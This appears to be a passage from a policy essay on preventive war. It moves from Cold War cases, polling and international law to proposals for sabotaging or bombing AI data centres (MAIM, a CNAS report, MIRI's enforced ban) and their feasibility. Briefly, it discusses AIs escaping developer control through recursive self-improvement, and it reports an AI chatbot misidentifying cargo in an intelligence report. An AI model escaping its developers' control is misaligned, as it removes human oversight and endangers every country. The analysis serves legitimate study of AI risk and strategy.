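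Trachtenberg's most disputed example is Franklin Roosevelt. He argues that Roosevelt cut off Japan's oil in July 1941 knowing this would probably lead to war, and that Roosevelt wanted a way into the war against Germany. Because Americans would not start a war as a deliberate act of policy, Roosevelt had an incentive to "stage-manage things" so that the country would appear to be the victim. Richard Betts finds this hard to accept, and Trachtenberg concedes that the link to Germany is more speculative than the rest. If Trachtenberg is right, the example supports both explanations, because Roosevelt acted on calculation but had to get around the public's objection on principle to starting a war.

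The longer American record can also be read in two ways. *Historical Trends on Preemption* contrasts President Jimmy Carter's view that Americans never start wars with the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that they have often done so when threats loomed. It adds that some of Gaddis's cases, such as the move into Florida, were responses to a breakdown of order rather than to a rival's growing strength.

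The debate over China is the clearest evidence that American officials worried about blame. They considered covert and joint attacks on Chinese nuclear plants, and in September 1964 they ruled out only an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. A principled objection to bombing the plants of a country that had not attacked would have applied to the covert and joint versions too. Concern about blame is also older than the norm that Silverstone describes. In 1914 the German leaders who wanted war with Russia insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

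The North Korean crisis of 1994 is a useful comparison because, by Silverstone's own account, the norm against preventive attack had weakened by then. He finds that the Clinton administration considered an attack "without a hint of the normative stigma" it had carried for earlier presidents, and decided against it because of the military risks.

| Case | Objection on principle | Expected cost | Outcome |
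|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950 | Strong | Very high | No attack |
| Chinese coast, 1955 | Strong | Moderate, with a risk of wider war | No attack |
| Cuba, 1962 | Strong, but only to surprise | Very high | Blockade, then a threat |
| China, 1964 | Weaker if provoked or shared | Moderate, with a risk of wider war | No attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Little | Very high | No attack |
| Iraq, 2003 | Disputed | Low, as Washington saw it | Invasion |

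Calculation can explain the decision in every row of the table, though 1955 is the hardest to explain this way. Principle alone cannot explain 1994. No president in the table turned down an attack that he thought was sure to work with little loss, so the record contains no clean test of principle. The moral objection probably mattered mainly through m, as political damage that leaders took seriously and sometimes looked for ways to avoid. It could still be decisive when the military case was close, as it was in 1964.

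In recent decades this drawback seems to have lessened in the United States. In September 2015 Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, said she would "not hesitate to use military force" if Iran tried to get a nuclear weapon. Military Strategy Magazine notes that other politicians hardly reacted. During the debate over North Korea in 2017, an article on Bunk observed that mainstream opponents of an attack objected to its likely consequences and hardly ever to the idea itself.

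The norm may have lasted longer elsewhere. In November 2008 Silverstone interviewed 120 graduate students and 18 academics at a university in Changsha, China, as well as a general and some of his colleagues at a military university. They overwhelmingly regarded Bush's doctrine as aggression. The sample was small, and Chinese citizens had an interest in opposing a doctrine that the United States might apply to their neighbours.

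### What voters will support

Survey experiments can separate principle from calculation more cleanly than historical cases can, because researchers can change one fact and hold the others fixed. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked American and British adults whether they would support a military strike on a country about to develop nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. A little over half of the Americans and about a third of the British supported a strike when the country was not a democracy. Support was about 11 percentage points lower in the United States and 13 points lower in Britain when the country was a democracy.

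Respondents thought a democracy less threatening than an autocracy and an attack on it less moral, while their expectations about costs and the chance of success explained little of the difference in support. Moral beliefs therefore affect public support for a preventive strike. But they hardly amount to a general rule against one, since about half of the American respondents supported bombing an autocracy's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union and China, the main targets of the Cold War proposals, were both autocracies.

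Other researchers later suggested that the word "democracy" had made respondents picture a mostly white population, and that race explained the result. In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed the critics' data. They found that respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country, and that calling the country a democracy still reduced support when the description also specified race.

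Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo in a study published in 2017. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* describes the scenario. Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members, and an invasion to end it would probably kill another 20,000. Respondents compared the invasion with one of three air attacks on an Iranian city.

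| Air attack | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

At least 59 per cent said they would support the president if he ordered the attack, even in the version with 2 million deaths. The public taboo therefore looks weak when American soldiers' lives are at stake. But Iran attacks first in this scenario, so the results do not show how many Americans would support a nuclear attack on a country that had not attacked.

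Silverstone (2004), in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, had looked for a norm more directly. In November 2003, eight months after the invasion of Iraq, his pollsters telephoned 800 registered American voters and asked about using force against states that posed no imminent threat, then against one suspected of developing weapons of mass destruction, and finally against Iran. Answers divided sharply by party and ideology, and Silverstone concluded that Americans shared no norm on preventive force. He also warned that a survey cannot easily separate people's ethics from their trust in the president or their expectations of success.

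None of this shows how a president would decide. Respondents do not have to give the order or live with the result, and researchers give them facts, such as the number of deaths, that real leaders can only guess at. The surveys also took place about forty years or more after the China debate. They can show that a president might find public support for an attack, which lowers m. Experiments with British members of parliament and with American and British officials suggest that polls influence them when they consider using nuclear weapons first.

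### What the law allows

The traditional legal test comes from an incident in December 1837, when British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A pre-emptive attack can meet this standard, but a preventive one cannot, because a state that fears what its rival will be able to do in five years has time to deliberate.

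The text of the United Nations Charter of 1945 is stricter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think "inherent" preserves the older right to act against an imminent attack. On either reading, the United States could not legally have bombed China's nuclear plants in 1964 on its own authority. The Security Council can authorise force against a more distant threat, but any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution.

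Trachtenberg disagrees with both readings. He argues that the officials who drafted the Charter never imagined that Article 51 ruled out preventive war, and that great powers would not have given up the right to judge their own security. Among the reviewers in Jervis and colleagues, Stephen Schuker agrees, while Dülffer objects that the relation between law and power may have changed since 1945.

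The Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487 on 19 June 1981, after Israel's preventive strike on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. The Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspection. The British delegate echoed Webster, saying there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence. Silverstone treats American support for the resolution as evidence of a norm against preventive attack. But the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Israel had broken the Charter by failing to exhaust peaceful means, which implied that a similar raid might be lawful once those means had failed. The resolution imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for breaking the law.

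Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 tried to change the standard. It acknowledged that lawyers had usually looked for visible preparations, such as mobilising armies, but argued that terrorists and "rogue states" with weapons of mass destruction might give no such sign. States therefore had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries". This removed timing, the element that had separated pre-emption from prevention. The Strategy also warned other nations not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression", without explaining who would judge. In 2004, a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general answered that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

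Defenders of preventive force reply that the Security Council is a poor judge. *The “Bush Doctrine”*, a law journal article, quotes former Pentagon official Walter Slocombe's point that requiring UN approval makes any action illegitimate if Russia or China strongly disapproves. This criticism of the veto is fair, but a state that acts alone is judging its own case.

### Walzer and the consequentialists

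Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known attempt to say when striking first is morally justified. Walzer thinks Webster's test is too narrow, and would allow a state to strike first if it faces a "sufficient threat". The enemy must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. He defends Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 by this standard. He condemns wars to preserve a balance of power, because he thinks a rival's growing strength is not in itself an injury, and these wars kill people whose government has so far done nothing to forfeit its right to be left alone.

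Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that this gives too much weight to timing. If an attack today would prevent many more deaths later, they see no reason to wait until the enemy is ready. A state that waits until an enemy is actively preparing a nuclear attack may also be too late to stop it. On these grounds, another commentary on History News Network calls Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria "undoubtedly wise", even if international law did not strictly permit them.

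The results depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and that without it there is a 1 per cent chance of a later war that kills a million. The expected loss from waiting is 10,000 lives. If the attack would halve the danger, it saves 5,000 lives on average, for a net gain of 4,000. But if it also has a 0.5 per cent chance of setting off a war on the same scale, that adds 5,000 expected deaths, for a net loss of 1,000 lives. No intelligence service can measure risks that finely. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck made much the same objection when he said he could not "look into Providence's cards".

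For this reason some consequentialists defend a general rule against preventive war. The philosopher David Luban argued in 2004 that a rule allowing it would make wars too frequent, since rivals are constantly gaining and losing strength and each can see the other as a future threat. He allowed a possible exception for a militaristic state that had a violent ideology and record and was building up the means to do serious harm. In 1963 many American officials would have said that China fit this description.

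## Proposals to use force against AI programmes

Luban's exception depended on what kind of state was building up its forces. Since 2023 several American writers have argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) could be dangerous enough to justify using force against a programme to build it, even in a state with an unremarkable ideology and record. Their proposals differ in who would attack, what would trigger the attack and what it would be for.

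### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that the great powers were already in a situation where, if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after "mutual assured destruction", in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

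They first argued that a decisive lead in AI would threaten other states' survival whether or not the leader could control its AI. A state that controlled a superintelligence might use it to overcome its rivals' defences, including their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control in its hurry, it would endanger everyone, so rivals could not feel safe even if they trusted its intentions. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most concerned about the point at which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next, which they thought could compress a decade of progress into a year. In Powell's terms, that would be a very large and rapid shift in power.

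Rivals would also have to be able to detect such a project before it was finished. Training the most advanced systems takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. These centres need as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Spies and hackers can find out what a company is training inside them.

The next premise is that these projects are easy to sabotage. A data centre needs power, cooling, working chips and uncorrupted software for months, and an attacker has to disrupt only one. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore concluded that rivals would threaten sabotage rather than wait to see who won, and that each state would hold back because it expected its own bid to fail.

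Despite its name, MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, because sabotage takes away what the racing state hoped to gain. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, and its project costs 20 and has an even chance of succeeding. Without interference, the project returns 50 on average, so the state goes ahead. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of stopping it, the average return falls to 15, which is less than the cost, so the state does better to hold back. The state breaks even when rivals have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project.

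The argument depends heavily on its premises about detection and sabotage, as some invented numbers show. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, and a 70 per cent chance of disabling it once they have noticed, their overall chance of stopping it is only 56 per cent, which is too low to deter the state from racing.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats it as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals' AI programmes, by cyberattacks on data centres or even by strikes on the chips and power supplies that training needs. The forecast applies to the United States as much as to China. Hendrycks and his co-authors used it to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would see the project and have strong reason to sabotage it.

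### From espionage to air strikes

Hendrycks and his co-authors described the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation:

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what a rival is training, and where |
| Covert sabotage | Uses hackers or blackmailed insiders to spoil the training data or the finished model |
| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or nearby power plants |
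| Physical attack | Strikes the data centres |
| Wider conflict | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Their model for covert sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 while making the failures look like ordinary faults. They thought a rival could similarly degrade a training run so that the finished system performed disappointingly and its developers did not know why. They also thought physical attacks on data centres would probably be unnecessary, because less drastic steps would usually be enough.

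They also proposed ways to keep these attacks from leading to war. They said governments should tell each other in advance which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond, so that a state whose data centre was attacked would not mistake this for the start of a general war. Governments should also distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, which rivals would leave alone. Better cyberweapons would give leaders an alternative to bombing.

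They also suggested building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. This would make the threat easier to believe, since a government is more likely to bomb an isolated building in a desert than one in a suburb. They wanted states to move towards inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm compliance without revealing trade secrets. Inspections would also make an attack based on mistaken intelligence less likely.

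MAIM is one part of a broader strategy. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists, and to strengthen the American economy and armed forces, partly by making more chips at home. They left room for states to develop superintelligence later, more slowly and under supervision, and did not call for a permanent ban.

### Stokes on stopping China

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Barack Obama, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published it on 27 August 2026. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would then compete. He does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive.

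Stokes ends his summary with nine recommendations. The one that attracted attention is for the United States to hold "a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This is a recommendation to plan, and the exercise could well persuade officials not to attack. He also recommends better ways to track China's progress, diplomatic channels with Beijing to discuss AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

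In the body of the report, Stokes describes in more detail what intervention could mean. He divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because governments already treat them to some extent as normal behaviour short of war.

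He then turns to bombing. "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," he writes, but he adds that this would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him as saying it would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. American agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war with China.

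The United States leads by some months in the most advanced models, so Stokes imagines a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps building on China's strength in robotics. He considers attacks both before and after China has AGI. Only the earlier attack would be a preventive strike in the sense of the Cold War proposals, because the later one would target a capability that China already had and might use to retaliate. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable", so it may be hard to know which kind of attack it would be.

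Other parts of his analysis make an attack look less worthwhile. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI developers as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, start from the danger that the winner would dominate everyone else.

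Stokes was more direct at an online event on 3 September. According to SETN's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」*, a Taiwanese news report, he urged the United States to start preparing for "extreme measures", including state-backed espionage and strikes on Chinese data centres. He wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn about the weapons and then "work backwards from the science to the policy implications". He was still talking about preparation, and did not say that China was close enough to AGI for an attack to make sense.

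The headlines were blunter. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the idea as a direct instruction from a former Obama official. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) told German readers that the United States "should" bomb China's AGI data centres. Someone who read only these would think Stokes wanted the attack itself.

The reaction was hostile, though some of the criticism applies to the report itself as well as to the headlines. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that bombing data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. WinFuture reports that Chinese state media equated the use of armed force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism. They also feared that merely discussing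 it in Washington would harden attitudes when the two countries needed to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

### Force to uphold a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, also accept that governments might have to bomb data centres. But they do not want any country to win the race, because they believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it.

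In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

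In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares again argued for a treaty ban backed by force. They wanted the major powers to tell any government that refused to join that they feared for their own lives, so that it would understand why they might attack and how to avoid an attack.

MIRI researchers set out the details in a draft agreement published in November 2025. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor of the time, would have to keep the hardware in a facility open to monitoring.

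If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, the parties to the proposed agreement could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. These would be a last resort. Except in an emergency, the parties would first try measures such as trade restrictions. They would also agree in advance not to treat a justified protective action as aggression or retaliate against it. A government could still break this promise, and countries that had not signed would not be bound by it.

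An air strike under this agreement would look much like one by a state trying to win the race, except that the attackers would have given up what they were forbidding. An American government that bombed a Chinese data centre to protect its lead would go on training its own systems, and China could stay safe only by accepting permanent inferiority. Under a ban, American data centres would be subject to the same inspections as Chinese ones and, in principle, to the same attacks. A state could avoid being bombed by obeying a rule that everyone else was also obeying. Russell's early ultimatum also combined international control with a threat of war, although one side already had the weapon.

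| | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Stokes | Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Any threatened rival | United States | States enforcing the ban |
| Target | Any state seeking AI dominance | China | Anyone breaking the ban, members and non-members alike |
| Trigger | A destabilising bid for superintelligence | Evidence that China is about to build AGI, or has | A forbidden training run or unmonitored chips |
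| Means | Mostly sabotage and cyberattack, with bombing in reserve | Options to study, from theft and cyberattack to bombing | Sanctions, then sabotage or bombing as a last resort |
| Purpose | Deter every state from racing alone | Stop China from getting AGI first | Prevent anyone from building superintelligence |

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

No government is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI programme, but Iran attacked data centres during the war of 2026. On 1 March, the day after the war began, its drones damaged three that belonged to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing company. Amazon said that drones hit two of them directly, in the United Arab Emirates, and that a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power to the equipment, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

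Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites, called availability zones, so that customers' services can keep running if one site fails. In the Emirates the attack badly disrupted two of the three zones at once, and some services failed as a result. *Data Center Warfare*, an essay on defending AI infrastructure, reports that banks and payment platforms were among the businesses affected. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, to be legitimate military targets.

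These attacks were wartime retaliation. Iran was already under attack and was hitting American bases and other civilian infrastructure across the region. The three Amazon sites provided ordinary computing to businesses, and nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to delay an American AGI. Iran was making the war more damaging for the United States and the countries that hosted American forces. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that rivals may attack data centres for the same reason as the centres multiply.

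The attacks showed that relatively cheap weapons can put a large data centre out of action, but the data centres most relevant to MAIM or to Stokes's argument would be harder to attack. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside those countries, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Iran could hit Amazon's data centres without attacking American territory, but a government that wanted to destroy the main American or Chinese AI projects would have to bomb the homeland of a nuclear power.

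## Do the nuclear precedents apply to AI?

When American officials debated bombing China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, China had no usable nuclear weapons. It now has several hundred, and it is the country whose AI programme American writers most often discuss attacking. An attack on that programme would also depend on six assumptions, several of which were easier to check in the nuclear case. The rival's success would have to be intolerable, and the attacker would have to know when the rival was getting close and which sites to hit. Destroying those sites would have to delay the rival by a useful amount of time, the retaliation would have to be bearable, and other powers would have to stay out of the conflict. If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would be true only about a quarter of the time.

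### Would a rival's lead be intolerable?

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. An American promise to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

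Some critics doubted that one country could get so far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that the United States and China were probably only months apart. The two countries were still months apart in late 2026.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help, a process they call "intelligence recursion". If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. They add that governments cannot base their security on the hope that intelligence recursion will never happen when most leading companies are planning for it.

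In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr expects a slower change, with superintelligence coming in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He thinks even a brilliant AI would have to wait while people tested its discoveries and manufactured its inventions. Fearon, writing in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is also sceptical. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

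Kennedy called a Chinese bomb intolerable, but the United States later tolerated one. That precedent is an imperfect guide to AI, because by 1963 officials had known for eighteen years what a nuclear weapon could do, while nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. A Chinese bomb also could hurt Americans only if somebody set it off, whereas an AI that escaped its developers' control could harm every country, whatever the developers wanted. Rendall and colleagues count this loss of control as a third danger of an AI race, alongside being overtaken by a rival and starting a war. For anyone who takes that danger seriously, the case for stopping an AI project, whether a rival's or one's own, is stronger than the case for stopping a nuclear programme was in 1964.

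Neither government seems to see the danger this way yet. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it could also lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control.

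### Recognising the dangerous moment

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague a threshold for an attack. They propose instead the point at which a rival has a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objects that no outsider could reliably tell when this had begun. AI already helps with AI research and takes over a little more of it with each new model, so a government could cross the threshold in steps each too small to justify an attack. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, whether or not its developers intend this. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training, so a foreign intelligence service, which would know less than they do, would find it even harder to judge.

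Abecassis also warns that the last stage might be over before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody has shut down the American power grid, even though the generals haven't defined "sufficiently".

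Recursive self-improvement could begin inside a company without any outward sign, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout, so the power grid is not a close comparison. American analysts misjudged the date of China's first nuclear test, but they could photograph the test tower and collect debris from the explosion. An AI project might not produce any comparable evidence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that the tests researchers use to measure them are often wrong.

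Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular because a government cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can already see whether the rival has crossed it. It could instead threaten other targets, such as the rival's ordinary industry, but that would be blackmail and might lead to war. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could observe both, but a line that early would require states to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

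The same complaint appears elsewhere, including in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM did not create it. They are right that governments would worry about hidden projects even without MAIM. But a false alarm will do more harm if a government has promised to attack when it detects a bid for superintelligence.

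False alarms could be common even if the intelligence were good. Suppose one large AI project in fifty is a real bid for superintelligence, and analysts identify 90 per cent of the real bids but raise the alarm over 5 per cent of the ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would identify 18 real bids and wrongly accuse 49 ordinary projects, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

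### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly acted on a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. It began planning to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

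According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

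CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a government can board a cargo ship without starting a war. But it is worrying how quickly the mistake led to action. American analysts wrongly believed for more than a year that Baotou had a plutonium reactor, and in that time several officials questioned whether an attack made sense. In 2026 a chatbot's error led to an armed operation before anyone had checked it. The Americans would probably have discovered the error once they searched the ship, whereas an air force that bombed the wrong data centre could not undo the attack.

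### Finding and destroying the right sites

In 1964 the Americans knew of two main Chinese plants and were wrong about what one of them did. An attacker today would face many more AI sites. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised MAIM soon after it was published. Mazarr, restating their argument, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

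Hendrycks and Khoja think the most important targets are few and exposed. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and argue that better protection would take time and effort away from research.

Both sides are partly right, because the number of targets depends on whether the rival can move its project. An attacker might need to destroy only a few buildings to interrupt a training run. But suppose the project needs 30 per cent of the rival's computing power, and the rival has 200 equal data centres, any of which it could use. The attacker would then have to destroy more than 140 of them to stop the project from restarting. The real number would be smaller, since many data centres lack the right chips or fast enough connections between them.

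A strike on an AI programme is still easier than a nuclear first strike, because one surviving missile can destroy a city, while a single surviving data centre may be too small to finish training a frontier model. The attacker loses this advantage once the rival has finished training, because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and its owner can copy it to many places.

Cyber sabotage would avoid bombing, but it might not do enough damage. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. A rival may have several types of AI hardware, owned by several companies, and the operators could limit an attack by switching off the power.

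### How much time an attack would gain

The most important files saved from a training run are the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learns. A trillion weights stored at a common level of precision take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers regularly save copies during training, and Abecassis points out that after sabotage they could go back to the last good one. Most researchers do not work in the data centres, so they would survive an attack on the buildings and could continue their work.

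The attacker would therefore gain time mainly by destroying computing power. Suppose a project needs six more months and loses 60 per cent of its chips. With the remaining 40 per cent, the same work would take 15 months, so the attack would delay the project by nine months. The delay would be shorter if the government took over chips from other companies, or if researchers found methods that need less computing power.

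A nine-month delay would be a poor result from bombing a nuclear programme, but in AI it could be longer than the leader's whole advantage. If China were three months behind, an attack that delayed American developers by nine months could put it six months ahead, provided the United States did not retaliate. Because even a short delay could decide a close race, an attack is more tempting than the nuclear precedents suggest.

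A longer delay would probably require an attack on chip production. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and American companies depend on them too. If the United States attacked chip production there, it would cripple its own AI industry. A Chinese attack might start a war over the island.

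Abecassis reports that in war games on this subject, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but he had not seen sabotage, or even bombing, stop AI development altogether in any exercise. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game do not behave exactly like governments. The pattern is similar to Iraq after the Osirak raid, when the government lost a reactor but kept its scientists and expanded the programme in secret. The comparison is weakest on what survives an attack, because Iran had to hide hundreds of kilograms of uranium, while a company could send a copy of its model to another continent in hours.

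A delay is valuable only if someone uses the time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off a dangerous bid for "some years" while states build a more reliable system of verification. A nine-month delay is unlikely to be long enough for that, particularly if the attack has ended the negotiations.

### Stopping a project and punishing an attack

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, and is most stable when neither side can destroy the other's forces. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping an AI project before it succeeds, so each side's projects have to remain vulnerable. Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance, which depended on neither side being able to launch a first strike.

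Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They describe MAIM as "AI preemption" and compare it to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, though most such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by whether it guarantees retaliation. Sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

But vulnerability also gives each side a reason to hurry. MAIM's supporters advise against drastic measures to protect data centres because these threaten the balance. A state's rivals might attack before the protection is finished. The RAND critics also argue that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could then prevent any attack. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing suspicion.

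Another objection is that the prize is too big. If superintelligence offers something like world domination, a state may gamble on it even when its project will probably fail. Let W be the value of success, p the chance that the project would succeed if nobody interfered, s the chance that rivals stop it, and K its cost. The state goes ahead when:

p(1 − s)W > K

In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, rivals needed a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project. If the prize is 1,000, they need a 96 per cent chance.

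A low cost has the same effect as a large prize. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to give it up voluntarily. Much of the spending on frontier AI would also be useful for ordinary business, so K should include only the extra cost of racing, which may be small.

| Situation (p = 0.5) | W | K | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
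|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate prize | 100 | 20 | 60% |
| Very large prize | 1,000 | 20 | 96% |
| Moderate prize, most spending useful anyway | 100 | 2 | 96% |
| Very large prize, but 40% of successes end in an equally large disaster | 1,000 or −1,000 | 20 | 80% |
| Very large prize, with a punishment worth 300 if stopped | 1,000 | 20 | 60% |

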